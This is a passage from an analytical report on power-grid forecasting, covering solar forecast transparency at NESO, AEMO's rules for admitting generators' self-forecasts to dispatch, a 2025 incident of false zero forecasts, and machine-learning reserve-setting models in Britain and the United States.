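Her complaint is even stronger for solar. The accuracy measures that NESO has agreed with Ofgem, the energy regulator, cover day-ahead forecasts of demand and wind. For February 2026, NESO (2026) reported an error of 717 MW for demand and 5.05% for wind. Solar has no equivalent measure, although NESO lists solar inaccuracies among the causes of its demand errors. NESO would struggle to meet Porter's request for one-minute figures for embedded solar, because the PV Live estimates used to score forecasts are half-hourly. It could practically publish errors at four and eight hours ahead, which would show how Quartz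 performs on each side of the handover between its two models.

NESO has since accepted part of the case for openness. After consulting the industry, it promised to publish more forecast data, and in June 2026 it listed probabilistic forecasts among the information it would release over the following year. If these include solar and NESO keeps each forecast with its issue time, anyone could score them against PV Live.

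All the accuracy figures for Quartz so far come from Open Climate Fix or NESO, the project's two partners. NESO plans to trial at least one outside forecasting company, which could provide a useful benchmark if the trial covers solar and NESO publishes the results.

Evidence from 2026 is limited. NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026) shows that the daily peak in embedded solar output fell by 4.7 GW, from 13.4 GW on 3 August to 8.7 GW on 4 August. A drop that large is a serious test of a day-ahead forecast, but the table gives only actual output. Ofgem has also ordered NESO to review the strain on the grid during extreme heat in the week of 22 June, but NESO's notice of that review doesn't mention solar forecasts.

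## Letting generators' own forecasts into automatic dispatch in Australia

In Australia's main electricity market, a wind or solar farm's five-minute target depends on a forecast of what the farm could produce at the end of the interval. AEMO makes that forecast for every farm, but since January 2019 a farm's owner has been able to replace it with a self-forecast. AEMO tests each farm's past forecasts, reverts to its own forecast when a self-forecast is missing, and can exclude a farm's self-forecasts altogether, but nobody reviews the individual values before dispatch uses them.

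### From a forecast to a dispatch target

AEMO's forecasts come from the Australian Wind Energy Forecasting System (AWEFS) and its solar equivalent, ASEFS. Both combine statistical models with numerical weather prediction. They use live measurements from each farm, data from several weather providers, fixed details of the site, and the number of turbines or inverters available. AEMO relied on an outside supplier for these systems until 23 November 2022, when it switched to its own.

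WattClarity's *What inputs and processes determine a semi-scheduled unit's availability for dispatch?* (2023) explains how a forecast becomes a dispatch target. The market system selects either the farm's own forecast or AEMO's. If the farm's bid offers less than that forecast, the system lowers the figure to match the bid. The result is the highest target that the dispatch engine, the software that finds the cheapest way to meet demand, can set for the farm. If the forecast is 80 MW and the bid offers 75 MW, the target can be anything up to 75 MW.

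Most large wind and solar farms in this market are "semi-scheduled", which means they can normally produce whatever the weather allows. They have to stay at or below their target only when AEMO applies a cap, for example because a power line is at capacity. If a cloud cuts a solar farm's output to 65 MW when its target is 75 MW, other generators or batteries have to supply the missing 10 MW. AEMO pays some of them to make these corrections every few seconds, a service called regulation.

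A self-forecast has to describe what the plant could produce. AEMO's *Participant Forecasting FAQ* (2023) rules out forecasts that reflect the owner's market intentions, because owners express those through the prices they bid. The forecast also has to ignore the network limits that AEMO manages, because the dispatch engine already applies them.

### The 2018 trial

AEMO began the scheme in 2018 with the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA), forecasting companies and wind and solar generators. They wanted to know whether five-minute forecasts from the farms would work better in dispatch than those from AWEFS and ASEFS. There was reason to expect an improvement because a forecasting company can tune a model to a single site.

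AEMO consulted on two drafts of the rules for admitting self-forecasts before publishing its final decision, *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2018). Self-forecasts were connected to live dispatch the following month, according to AEMO's *Archive of Market Participant 5-Minute Forecast working group*. AEMO never made self-forecasting compulsory. Its *Participant Forecasting* still lists lower forecast error and greater autonomy for generators as expected benefits, without giving measured results.

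One improvement since then has been a later deadline for self-forecasts. At first they had to arrive 70 seconds before the five-minute interval began. AEMO cut this to 15 seconds in January 2022 and 10 seconds in April 2023. Because each forecast is for the end of the interval, the two changes shortened the minimum lead time from 370 seconds to 310, or by 16%. The shorter lead time matters most for solar farms when small clouds are passing. In slides on the first change, AEMO (2022) showed accuracy gains at individual wind and solar units, but noted that its other improvements made the effect of the deadline hard to isolate.

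### The admission test

Version 4 of the rules, AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023), took effect on 7 August 2023. A farm submits forecasts to AEMO's live system for at least eight weeks, during which AEMO does not use them in dispatch. AEMO then applies four requirements.

| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Reliability | A forecast arrived at least 10 seconds before the interval in at least 95% of intervals |
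| Enough evidence | AEMO can score the forecast in at least 60% of intervals |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | No higher than that of AEMO's forecast |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | No higher than that of AEMO's forecast |

If the forecast fails, AEMO repeats the test each week with another week of data, up to 16 weeks. For solar farms it counts only the intervals from early morning to 9pm, because correct forecasts of zero at night would make any model look good.

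The two error tests can give different results, as six intervals show.

| Forecast | Errors (MW) | MAE (MW) | RMSE (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-forecast | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 30 | 5 | 12.2 |
| AEMO's forecast | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |

The self-forecast has the lower MAE but twice the RMSE, so AEMO would reject it. Rejecting it makes sense for dispatch because regulation can absorb a steady run of 6 MW errors more easily than a single unexpected 30 MW error.

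AEMO can score a forecast only when it knows what the farm could have produced. If the farm's target was at least as high as the forecast, AEMO uses the farm's actual output. If the target was lower, the farm may have produced less than it could because it was following instructions, so AEMO uses "possible power", the farm's own live estimate of what it could have generated. The farm then supplies both the forecast and the figure AEMO checks it against. If the farm doesn't send an estimate, AEMO leaves the interval out. In 2022 AEMO lowered the evidence threshold from 80% to 60%, which helped farms whose output is often restricted by network limits.

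AEMO's test scores a farm's overall forecast and doesn't examine how a machine-learning model works. AEMO deals with the farm's owner, not with the forecasting company. Owners have to notify AEMO of new models, and AEMO expects them to have tested those models beforehand. But the rules don't describe a separate eight-week trial for a new model within a forecast that AEMO has already accepted.

### What the weekly test lets through

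Once AEMO has admitted a forecast, it reassesses it every Tuesday over the previous one, four and eight weeks. To pass, the forecast must match or beat AEMO's on both MAE and RMSE over at least one of those periods. AEMO includes the one-week period to credit improved models promptly, and the longer periods to cover more kinds of weather and reduce the chance that too few usable intervals will prevent an assessment.

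Under the any-window rule, a forecast can remain in dispatch for weeks after it becomes worse than AEMO's. Suppose AEMO's forecast always misses by 5 MW, while a farm's own forecast misses by 4 MW for many weeks and then by 6 MW after a faulty update. The table shows the RMSE of the farm's forecast at each Tuesday test.

| Weeks since the update | One-week RMSE | Four-week RMSE | Eight-week RMSE | Result |
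|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 | Stays in dispatch |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.6 | Stays in dispatch |
| 3 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 4.8 | Stays in dispatch |
| 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 | AEMO suppresses it |

The worse forecast therefore sets targets for four weeks. It could return after a single good week, even if the eight-week record was still poor.

The rule is also lenient towards forecasts that are no better than AEMO's. If only one error measure counted, a self-forecast as good as AEMO's would pass a test over a single period about half the time. With three overlapping periods, it would pass about 74% of the time, assuming each week's result is independent. Requiring both MAE and RMSE lowers that figure somewhat. The leniency is reasonable if the aim is to avoid switching sources every Tuesday because of luck, but it makes a forecast's use in dispatch weak evidence that it is better than AEMO's.

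A poor forecast can also stay in dispatch because data are missing. If AEMO can't score at least 60% of the intervals in any of the three periods, the forecast keeps its current status, and the 95% reliability requirement applies only at admission. Owners can also suppress their own forecasts, and AEMO doesn't score those intervals. This is useful when an owner knows its forecast is wrong, because dispatch then uses AEMO's. But an owner that suppresses its forecast whenever conditions are difficult is scored only on the easier intervals.

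### When suppression resumed in 2023

AEMO paused the weekly suppressions when it introduced its new forecasting systems in November 2022, to give farms time to adapt. WattClarity, an analysis site run by a company that sells electricity market software, reported in *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance* that AEMO's forecasts had improved by more than 10%, which made the test harder to pass. WattClarity expected a surge of suppressions when the pause ended on 28 February 2023.

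AEMO suppressed the forecasts of only four units that day: Ross River Solar Farm in Queensland and the three stages of Hornsdale Wind Farm in South Australia. It reinstated those of two units at Lake Bonney Wind Farm. To find out why AEMO had suppressed so few, WattClarity built its own version of the weekly test. Outside the pause, this version matched AEMO's decisions for most of the roughly 80 units it covered. For 28 February, however, it indicated that AEMO should have suppressed the forecasts of 12 units whose forecasts stayed in dispatch.

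WattClarity suggested that AEMO may have excluded extra intervals because of computer problems, which would have left some units with too little data to assess. When WattClarity removed the 60% threshold from its own version of the assessment, only one or two more units failed in a typical week, so most of the forecasts that farms submitted were good enough to pass. The analysis couldn't show how the farms would have done in the intervals when they submitted nothing. WattClarity had earlier found that some units' self-forecasts were missing from dispatch while AEMO was capping their output.

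In the first quarter of 2025, dispatch used self-forecasts in 47% of intervals for semi-scheduled solar units, according to WattClarity's *Adoption and use of dispatch self-forecasting for solar units, Q1 2025*. The other 53% can include intervals in which the farm had never taken part, AEMO had suppressed its forecast or the owner had withdrawn it, so the figure does not measure how many forecasts failed the test.

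### Priority numbers and fallback

A farm can submit several forecasts for the same interval, perhaps from different companies, and give each a priority number. Dispatch ignores any forecast the farm has marked as suppressed and uses the remaining one with the highest number, or the most recent if there is a tie. If no valid self-forecast arrives in time, dispatch uses AEMO's forecast.

This arrangement handles a missing forecast well, but a wrong forecast that arrives on time is more dangerous. Measurements from a farm's equipment carry a flag that marks bad data, while a self-forecast has no such flag. The rules require a self-forecast to be at least zero and no higher than the unit's maximum capacity or any local technical limit expected to apply. A badly wrong value can still fall within that range.

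AEMO's control room watches for gross errors and can suppress a farm's self-forecasts if they threaten the market or the security of the grid. Staff may wait up to two intervals, or 10 minutes, so the forecasting company can act first, but they can move faster in an emergency. Suppression applies to every self-forecast for the affected unit, including those from a backup supplier, and staff can't reverse it before the next Tuesday assessment. It doesn't affect forecasts AEMO has already received, so a bad value can still set one more target.

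An owner therefore has a strong reason to catch its own mistakes. If it suppresses a faulty forecast itself, a second supplier's forecast can take over immediately, and the first can return as soon as it works again.

### How payments affect the forecast

Farms also have a financial reason to forecast well. Before June 2025, AEMO recovered the cost of frequency regulation partly according to how much each generator's deviations from its target had added to the need for it. Frequency Performance Payments, which began that month, charge generators whose deviations push frequency away from normal and pay those whose deviations help restore it.

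Renew Economy's *Frequency penalties are costing some solar farms millions* reports that solar farms paid 32% of the penalties between June 2025 and April 2026 but produced only 8.7% of the electricity. Batteries gained most from the rewards, followed by coal and hydro plants. The figures come from Julian de Hoog, founder of the solar forecasting company Solstice AI, who has a commercial interest in persuading farms that forecast errors are expensive.

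De Hoog's best evidence that farms can reduce these costs comes from three solar farms in the Kerang area of Victoria. On 3 November 2025, one paid more than A$2 per megawatt-hour, another earned about that much, and the third paid just under A$1. Farms that close together have similar weather, so he attributed the difference to forecasting and operating decisions. But one day's results from three farms aren't enough to show how much each of those contributed. Better solar forecasts also can't remove the 22% of solar farms' frequency costs that arise at night, about A$1.47 million over the period.

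The payments can also reward a misleading forecast. Suppose a farm expects to produce 80 MW while the grid's frequency is low. If it submits a forecast of 75 MW and produces 80 MW, it appears to be helping with an extra 5 MW without having changed its output. If the frequency turns high, the same deviation counts against it. Misstating the forecast is profitable only if the owner can predict whether frequency will be high or low over the next five minutes, which is sometimes possible because an imbalance often lasts for several intervals.

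In 2023, while the earlier charges applied, WattClarity reported that some farms appeared at times to submit self-forecasts that overestimated or underestimated their output to reduce regulation costs. It did not name the farms or measure the effect.

The weekly test is a poor check on this. Suppose a farm's honest forecast is 3 MW too high half the time and 3 MW too low the other half, while AEMO's misses by 6 MW in either direction. If the owner lowered every forecast by 4 MW, the errors would be 1 MW and 7 MW, both too low. The farm's MAE would be 4 MW and its RMSE 5 MW, both still below AEMO's 6 MW, so it would pass. If 20 farms did the same, their combined forecast would be 80 MW too low on average. AEMO could detect this by publishing each unit's average signed error alongside its MAE and RMSE, and checking whether the sign changes with the grid's frequency.

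Rules on conduct have to cover problems that accurate forecasts don't prevent. AEMC, which makes the market's rules, published a case for tightening the conduct rules after some semi-scheduled generators cut their output to zero when prices turned negative, without an instruction or a valid new bid. Even if their forecasts of available output were accurate, dispatch had scheduled power that didn't arrive. The regulator's guide to the stricter duties, AER's *Semi-Scheduled Generator Compliance Bulletin* (2022), covers forecasting before dispatch as well as following targets.

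### Thirty-four forecasts of zero

On 19 August 2025 a software update at one forecasting company caused the self-forecasts for 34 wind and solar plants to fall to zero. McArdle (2025), in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*, quotes AEMO's finding that the false values lasted from 11:45 to 12:15 and created a surplus of about 1,550 MW.

The dispatch engine gave the plants targets of 0 MW and dispatched other generators to replace them. AEMO had applied no cap, so the targets did not require the plants to stop. Many kept producing at nearly their previous level, and the grid received their power as well as the replacement power.

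WattClarity reproduced AEMO's account of what followed. Frequency left its normal range at 11:52 and peaked at 50.21 hertz at 12:06, above the normal limit of 50.15. The forecasting company noticed the fault and suppressed all its forecasts, and dispatch then automatically returned to AWEFS and ASEFS. AEMO also bought more regulation to lower output, and from 12:10 it raised the requirement to 400 MW, according to WattClarity's *High level view of some contributing factors to 19 August frequency spike*. Frequency returned to its normal range after about 19 minutes.

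The fallback worked once someone triggered it, but triggering it took too long. Total solar availability stayed at the false level for four dispatch intervals, twice as long as the control room usually allows for a gross error. According to AEMO, the forecasting company, not the control room, suppressed the forecasts.

Each forecast of zero was within the permitted range, and a single solar farm can fall to zero for ordinary reasons, such as a failed connection. Thirty-four plants are far less likely to do so at once around noon. AEMO already had its own forecast for each plant, so its software could have compared the total of those forecasts with the total of the plants' own. A rule that switched to AEMO's forecasts whenever the totals differed by, say, 1,000 MW would have caught the fault before the first false targets went out. The threshold would need to be high, because a real storm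 can also make the two sets of forecasts differ.

The weekly test would probably not have excluded these forecasts either. Suppose a solar farm was producing 80 MW during the six false intervals, and its forecast normally has an RMSE of 4 MW, against 5 MW for AEMO's. If AEMO counts the same 204 intervals a day as in the admission test, the farm's RMSE for that week rises to 6.5 MW, so it fails. Its RMSE is only 4.8 MW over four weeks and 4.4 MW over eight, so it passes over both of those periods.

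AEMO kept the affected sites on its own forecasts until it was satisfied that the extra risk had passed, rather than leaving the decision to the test. The forecasting company changed how it releases software. AEMO described the event as a "system-level failure" beyond its control, and proposed that the market's Reliability Panel consider a standard for how far frequency may move in such cases. In November 2025, AEMO formally declared a scheduling error, which McArdle notes may entitle some generators to compensation.

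The scheme's weakness is that AEMO tests each farm separately, although one company can supply forecasts to many of them. This is how one company's fault could move 34 targets together. WattClarity's *Three broader questions (re)triggered by the Frequency Spike* attributes the fault to "one significant vendor" without naming it. AEMO could limit the damage from another such fault by requiring forecasting companies to introduce updates at a few farms first, or by capping the capacity that can depend on one company's software.

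### Large deviations in April 2026

Wind and solar farms can also miss their targets together without any fault in a self-forecast. WattClarity adds up the gaps between target and output across all semi-scheduled units and looks for intervals with unusually large totals. *An updated long-range trend of large instances of Aggregate Raw Off-Target (AggROT)* cites an earlier WattClarity analysis that found a sharp increase in collective deviations up to the end of 2023. Some increase was likely as more wind and solar farms connected, and the totals include farms that use AEMO's forecasts as well as those that supply their own.

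On 10 April 2026, four wind farms in Victoria deviated far from their targets just after a spike in the grid's frequency. WattClarity's *Four big Non-Conformances at Wind Farms* calls the timing coincidental and asks whether some unexplained fault was involved. A shared forecasting fault could explain the deviations, but so could a control or communications fault, or the farms' automatic response to the frequency change. There is no good evidence yet that self-forecasts contributed.

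AEMO's data can narrow down the cause. The day after dispatch, AEMO publishes the forecasts for every semi-scheduled unit and shows which one it used. If it was using its own forecasts for the four farms at the time, self-forecasts could not have set their targets. If it was using self-forecasts, an analyst could compare them with AEMO's forecasts and the farms' output. But AEMO omits the field identifying the model behind each forecast from the public files, so outsiders can't use them to tell whether the farms shared a supplier.

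## Setting reserve from forecast uncertainty

When an operator sets reserve at a quantile of the forecast error, a learned model can determine how much backup the control room holds. If the model predicts small errors for tomorrow, the control room holds less. Engineers usually discover a bad point forecast within hours, but a quantile that is too low can go unnoticed for months, because the errors that expose it are rare.

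### Fixed tables and changing weather

Britain's operator traditionally recalculated its reserve levels twice a year, when the clocks changed. Upward reserve covers a shortage of power, and downward reserve covers a surplus. ESO (2024) describes lookup tables built from three years of data, in which the main upward requirement depended only on the time of day and whether it was a weekday. The operator added a separate allowance for wind, but the tables could not account for most other changes in the weather.

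A simplified example shows the drawback of a fixed reserve. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW on calm days and 1,500 MW on windy ones, and half of all days are windy. A fixed reserve must be about 3,775 MW to fall short in only 0.3% of half-hours. Almost all the shortfalls come on windy days, when the risk is about 0.6%.

An operator that sets reserve separately for each type of day would hold 2,748 MW on calm days and 4,122 MW on windy ones. The average is 3,435 MW, which saves 340 MW at the same overall risk. But if the model mistakes a windy day for a calm one, the risk rises to about 3.4%, or 11 times the target.

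### What quantile regression learns

Quantile regression trains a model to predict a chosen quantile instead of an average, using a lopsided penalty called the quantile loss. For the 99.7% quantile, each megawatt of error that the reserve fails to cover adds 0.997 points to the penalty, and each spare megawatt adds 0.003. With a recommended reserve of 3,500 MW, an error of 1,500 MW leaves 2,000 MW spare, for a penalty of 6 points. An error of 4,000 MW leaves a shortfall of 500 MW, for a penalty of 498.5 points.

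Training with this penalty moves the model's recommendation towards the level at which reserve falls short in three of every 1,000 half-hours. If reserve falls short in ten of 1,000 half-hours, adding 1 MW would reduce the penalty by 10 × 0.997 = 9.97 points in those ten and increase it by 990 × 0.003 = 2.97 points in the others, so training raises the recommendation. With three shortfalls, the reduction and the increase are both 2.991 points, so the recommendation stays the same.

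The method doesn't require errors to follow a normal distribution, but it needs a lot of data because only three half-hours in every 1,000 should lie above the line.

### Britain's Dynamic Reserve Setting project

In spring 2021 National Grid ESO hired the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, to find out whether machine learning could recommend reserve a day ahead. The first version of the model, described in *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Evans, Kalair and colleagues, 2022), used half-hourly records from January 2018 to September 2021. Preparing the data took two-thirds of the project's time, according to National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2022).

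For each half-hour, the researchers added up the errors in demand, wind output, flows through cables to other countries and the capacity available from other power stations. They then trained the model on the total. This lets errors with opposite effects cancel. If wind output is 500 MW lower than forecast and demand is 400 MW lower, the system needs only 100 MW of upward reserve.

The researchers chose boosted trees and trained a separate model for each lead time from one to 24 hours. The inputs included the average and spread of wind-speed forecasts, embedded wind and solar output, the previous day's demand and calendar data. A neural network performed about as well but needed far more computing power.

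The reserve set by the four-hour model fell short in 0.43% of half-hours, compared with 2.66% for the operator's existing method. Both methods set aside about 3,540 MW on average. But they defined the required reserve differently, so the two shortfall rates are not directly comparable. The researchers also picked test days at random from the same years as the training days, which made them easier to predict than days in a future year.

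The first benefit was therefore fewer shortfalls rather than less reserve. A year later, National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023) reported that the model's recommended upward reserve was 380 MW lower than the existing method's, while its downward reserve was about the same. The team had meanwhile removed sudden plant failures from the errors the model had to cover, which may explain part of the reduction. Kalair's *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2024) put the average reduction at about 300 MW per half-hour.

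### An explanation with each recommendation

The control room required an explanation with every recommendation. National Grid ESO reported in 2022 that engineers could not work with "black box" models that gave no justification for their outputs. The researchers used SHAP, a method that splits a prediction into a baseline and a contribution from each input.

The baseline for 6:30pm on 2 June 2021, for example, was 3,553 MW. Embedded wind farms running at about 30% of capacity added 473 MW, and the time of day took off 114 MW. An expected change in wind speed added 93 MW, and differences in wind speed across the country added 89 MW. Smaller contributions brought the recommendation to 3,995 MW.

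The project's dashboard can group these contributions by type, such as wind or solar, and lets engineers choose how often they would accept a shortfall. Control-room staff work shifts and are often too busy for meetings, so the team collected feedback through an engineer who had moved to an office job but still worked one shift a week. National Grid ESO reports that staff received the explanations well.

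SHAP values show how each input contributed to the model's figure of 3,995 MW, but not whether that is enough. Kalair warns that nobody can isolate the influence of a single solar input, because the hour, season and temperature also carry information about the sun. A small solar contribution therefore doesn't necessarily mean that cloud hardly matters that day.

### What the risk figures say about the savings

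A year has 17,520 half-hours, so a target risk of 0.003 allows about 53 shortfalls. Kalair tested three upward-reserve models on data from after their training period, and all three exceeded the target risk.

| Model | Observed risk | Shortfalls a year | Average saving against a static model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours ahead | 0.006 | 105 | 266 MW |
| 8am the day before | 0.008 | 140 | 355 MW |
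| 11am the day before | 0.011 | 193 | 541 MW |

A shortfall here means the error was larger than the recommended reserve. It does not necessarily cause a blackout, because power plants running below full output for other reasons may fill the gap.

The savings increase with the risk of a shortfall. The 11am model saves the most and falls short most often, at nearly four times the target rate. Some of its 541 MW saving is therefore reserve it should have recommended. Kalair's experiments, which retrained the same model with extra data, show how closely the saving and the shortfall rate move together.

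| Data added to the 11am model | Observed risk | Shortfalls a year | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 193 | 541 MW |
| Carbon intensity of generation | 0.021 | 368 | 882 MW |
| Mix of generation | 0.005 | 88 | 388 MW |
| European weather | 0.005 | 88 | 12 MW |

The version using the generation mix kept most of the saving at less than half the original risk, while the version using European weather lost almost all of it. The control room could not use either version as it stands, because both relied on actual values that are unknown the day before. But the results suggest that the reported saving of 300 MW is not a safe estimate of how much reserve the operator could give up at its stated risk. A fair test would raise each model's recommendations until they met the target, then compare their average with that of a fixed table that met the same target.

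### Calibrating a very rare event

One way to correct such a model is to run it on a recent period it hasn't seen and find how many extra megawatts would bring shortfalls down to the target. If the answer is 200 MW, the operator adds 200 MW to every recommendation, and the saving falls by the same amount.

The right correction is hard to measure because shortfalls cluster. Evans and colleagues found that the error in one half-hour strongly predicts the error in the next. If shortfalls typically last for five half-hours, 53 short half-hours amount to only about 11 separate events. A well-calibrated model could then have anything from about 20 to 85 short half-hours in a year by chance alone, but a count of 193 is almost certainly not due to chance.

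Calibration is even harder to check for a particular kind of weather. Twenty stormy days contain 960 half-hours, and a model that met its target would set too little reserve in about three of them. An operator would need many years of storms to distinguish that rate from one twice as high. A model could also meet its annual target by setting too much reserve on calm days and too little on stormy ones, which would defeat the purpose of changing the reserve each day.

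The operator also has to decide whether to count half-hours with a shortfall or shortfall events, which can cover several half-hours. The project expressed its target as one shortfall in 365 half-hours, or about 48 half-hours a year. Evans and colleagues noted that the operator's own risk appetite concerns events and advised it to recalibrate the quantile accordingly.

Growth in wind and solar capacity can make an old calibration unsafe. The first version measured embedded wind as a share of capacity, so as the fleet grows, 30% represents more megawatts and larger possible errors. Boosted trees also can't extend a trend beyond their training data. The project's later software checks for changes in the data over time, but operators still have to retrain the model and count its shortfalls.

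### Swapping the solar forecast

Kalair also replaced the operator's national solar forecast with Open Climate Fix's point forecast and retrained the models to test whether this could reduce the reserve requirement. For upward reserve, the six-hour and 11am models did not select the new input. The 8am model saved another 133 MW, but its risk rose from 0.008 to 0.011.

A later version of the point forecast, which included PVNet, was no better. The six-hour model saved 286 MW more, but its risk rose from 0.006 to 0.013. The 11am model's risk fell from 0.011 to 0.008, but it saved 198 MW less. The six-hour results are identical to those for the European weather experiment, so one set may be a copying error.

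The researchers then added Open Climate Fix's probabilistic output. With it, the six-hour model saved 85 MW more, but risk rose from 0.006 to 0.008. The 11am model saved 98 MW more, but risk rose from 0.011 to 0.013. Each increase means about 35 more shortfalls a year. The probabilistic inputs were not selected for the 8am upward model, and the downward models saved slightly less with them.

Kalair concluded that a measure of solar uncertainty is more useful for setting reserve than a better point forecast. The reasoning makes sense, because the model has to predict the size of an error. But the evidence is weak, because removing all solar inputs also reduced the reserve, by 141 MW in the six-hour model at a risk of 0.009 and by 81 MW in the 11am model at a risk of 0.012.

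The 11am results also give some idea of how much the figures vary by chance. The original model did not use the national solar forecast, yet removing that forecast from the list of possible inputs changed the saving by 50 MW and raised the risk to 0.013. Technical settings had a much larger effect. Halving the number of trees and lowering the learning rate in the six-hour model with European weather reduced its saving by 460 MW.

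A later claim that Open Climate Fix's forecast could save up to 96 MW of reserve gives a figure close to the 98 MW result. If the claim is based on these experiments, it covers only the better of two models and omits the extra shortfalls. It would be more convincing if both versions were calibrated to the same risk.

The experiments may also have missed the main benefit of a better solar forecast. They changed the inputs to the reserve model, but apparently not the demand forecast whose errors the reserve has to cover. If a better solar forecast makes the demand forecast more accurate, a retrained model can recommend less reserve. NESO's finding that Quartz cut demand forecast error by 8% is better evidence for this benefit than the experiments are.

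Other data looked more promising than solar. Knowing the system's actual imbalance in advance would have cut the reserve by 148 MW in the six-hour model with little change in risk, though the operator would first have to learn to forecast that imbalance. Wind, the time of day and the month also influenced the models more than solar did.

### Whether the control room uses the model

In July 2023 National Grid ESO was still preparing to run the model in shadow mode, in which staff can see its recommendations but the operator doesn't rely on them. The model's next role was to guide purchases of Balancing Reserve, a service that secures capacity through a day-ahead auction for each half-hour.

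In the first auction, on 12 March 2024, ESO aimed to buy a flat 400 MW in each direction for every half-hour, rather than follow the model's changing recommendations. It planned to move next to larger fixed amounts for different times of day, and only then to a fully dynamic requirement. The launch notice likewise said that the model would inform ESO's targets later.

The model seems to have been in use by June 2025. NESO's *Regional Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2025) says the model "has delivered savings of hundreds of megawatts" per half-hour compared with the "previous" national method, but it also describes the 300 MW as an early estimate of potential savings. The Smith Institute's undated *Using explainable AI to reduce risk and improve efficiency* still calls NESO's current approach static and says the model could save over 300 MW "once implemented into the live environment".

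The most likely explanation is that the Smith Institute's page is older and that NESO now consults the model when it sets reserve. The project's original scope included automatically uploading results to control-room systems, but NESO's statement doesn't specify whether the recommendations are a default input. It also doesn't give the number of shortfalls since the change, and without that number the claimed savings are little evidence of how well the model performs.

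The team tuned one version of the model to run at 6am, in time for a morning auction. According to NESO's *Balancing Reserve*, the auction moved to the afternoon on 29 October 2025. NESO can now use later weather forecasts to decide how much reserve to buy, which may improve the model's results.

### Reserve by region

A national figure doesn't show where the reserve should be. If a power line out of Scotland is already full, spare capacity north of it can't cover a shortage in London. NESO began a regional version with the Smith Institute in September 2024 to avoid paying for reserve it can't use.

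Early results in NESO's 2025 report suggest that national conditions still strongly influence each region's reserve needs. Regional demand forecasts, embedded wind forecasts and air temperature add useful detail. NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)* lists the project as complete, with a proposed end date of January 2026 and spending of £700,000, but it does not list a final report. NESO has not announced that the regional models are in operation.

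Regional reserve requirements can add up to more than the national requirement. If two regions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW each, a 0.3% risk requires 2,748 MW in each, or 5,496 MW in total. If power can flow freely between them, their errors partly cancel and 3,886 MW is enough. A regional model can therefore increase the total unless it accounts for how much reserve neighbouring regions can share.

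### Learned reserve requirements in American markets

California's operator, CAISO, uses quantile regression to set the requirement for its flexible ramping product, which is capacity to cover unexpected changes in net demand. Its older method set the requirement at a percentile of recent forecast errors for the same time of day. The regression bases it on current forecasts of demand, wind and solar. For example, a hypothetical rule of 300 MW plus 8% of forecast solar output would require 1,100 MW when the solar forecast is 10,000 MW and 300 MW at night. The regression improves on the older method only if errors grow with the forecast. To tell whether it is better, an operator has to compare the average requirement under each method and how often errors exceed that requirement.

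MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, uses machine-learning forecasts to set reserve requirements in its day-ahead and real-time markets. *Dynamic Reserve* (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, 2026) describes the models, which predict "net uncertainty", a combination of errors in demand and renewable forecasts, generator outages, changes in trade with neighbouring grids and limits on power lines. The markets schedule energy and reserve together, so a higher requirement can change which plants run and what they earn, as well as how much spare capacity the control room has.

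MISO already uses this approach for Short-Term Reserve, which covers needs that arise within about half an hour, and is extending it to regulation and ramp capacity. Ghesmati and colleagues, who work for MISO, report more efficient scheduling and better reliability. Their summary omits the change in megawatts held and the number of shortfalls, so readers can't tell from it whether the efficiency came from better predictions or from accepting more risk.

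## Judging a forecast by its errors and by its value in operation

The meteorologist Allan Murphy argued in 1993 that people mean three things when they call a forecast good. Consistency is how well the forecast matches what the forecaster believes. Quality is how well it matches what happens, which is what MAE and RMSE measure. Value is the benefit someone gets from using the forecast to make a decision. Even a very accurate wind forecast has no value to the control room if it arrives too late to affect any decision.

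Operators mostly judge forecasts by their errors because these are easy to calculate. As Zack points out, many users know that the timing and size of ramps matter but still score suppliers on RMSE. The suppliers then tune their forecasts to minimize RMSE, which can make the forecasts worse at predicting ramps.

### When a late warning scores worse than none

Suppose clouds cut solar output by 1,000 MW from 1pm to 2pm. Forecast A predicts the dip from 2pm to 3pm, and forecast B predicts no dip.

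| Hour starting | Outturn (MW) | Forecast A (MW) | Error of A (MW) | Forecast B (MW) | Error of B (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 13:00 | 7,000 | 8,000 | +1,000 | 8,000 | +1,000 |
| 14:00 | 8,000 | 7,000 | −1,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 15:00 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |

A has an MAE of 500 MW and an RMSE of 707 MW. B's errors are lower on both measures, at 250 MW and 500 MW. Because of what forecasters call the double penalty, even a test like AEMO's, which uses both measures, would rank B higher, although B gave no warning.

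Forecast A is more useful to an engineer who responds to the predicted dip by keeping fast plant ready all afternoon. But if software schedules generation exactly to A, the system is still 1,000 MW short at 1pm and also has 1,000 MW too much at 2pm. A forecast that puts the dip an hour late is useful only if the person or software using it allows for errors in timing.

An operator can test for this by scoring events as well as individual hours. It might define a dip as a fall of at least 800 MW within an hour, and count a forecast dip as a hit if it comes within an hour of the real one. A would then count as a hit with a one-hour timing error, and B as a miss.

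The operator also has to count false alarms, because a forecast that predicts a dip every day will never miss one. In a year with 50 dips, one supplier might issue 100 warnings and catch 40 dips, while another issues 40 warnings and catches 30. If preparing for each warning costs £10,000 and each missed dip costs £100,000, relying on the first supplier costs £2 million a year and relying on the second costs £2.4 million. If a missed dip costs only £40,000, the first costs £1.4 million and the second £1.2 million, so the ranking reverses.

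### Accurate models that miss the ramps

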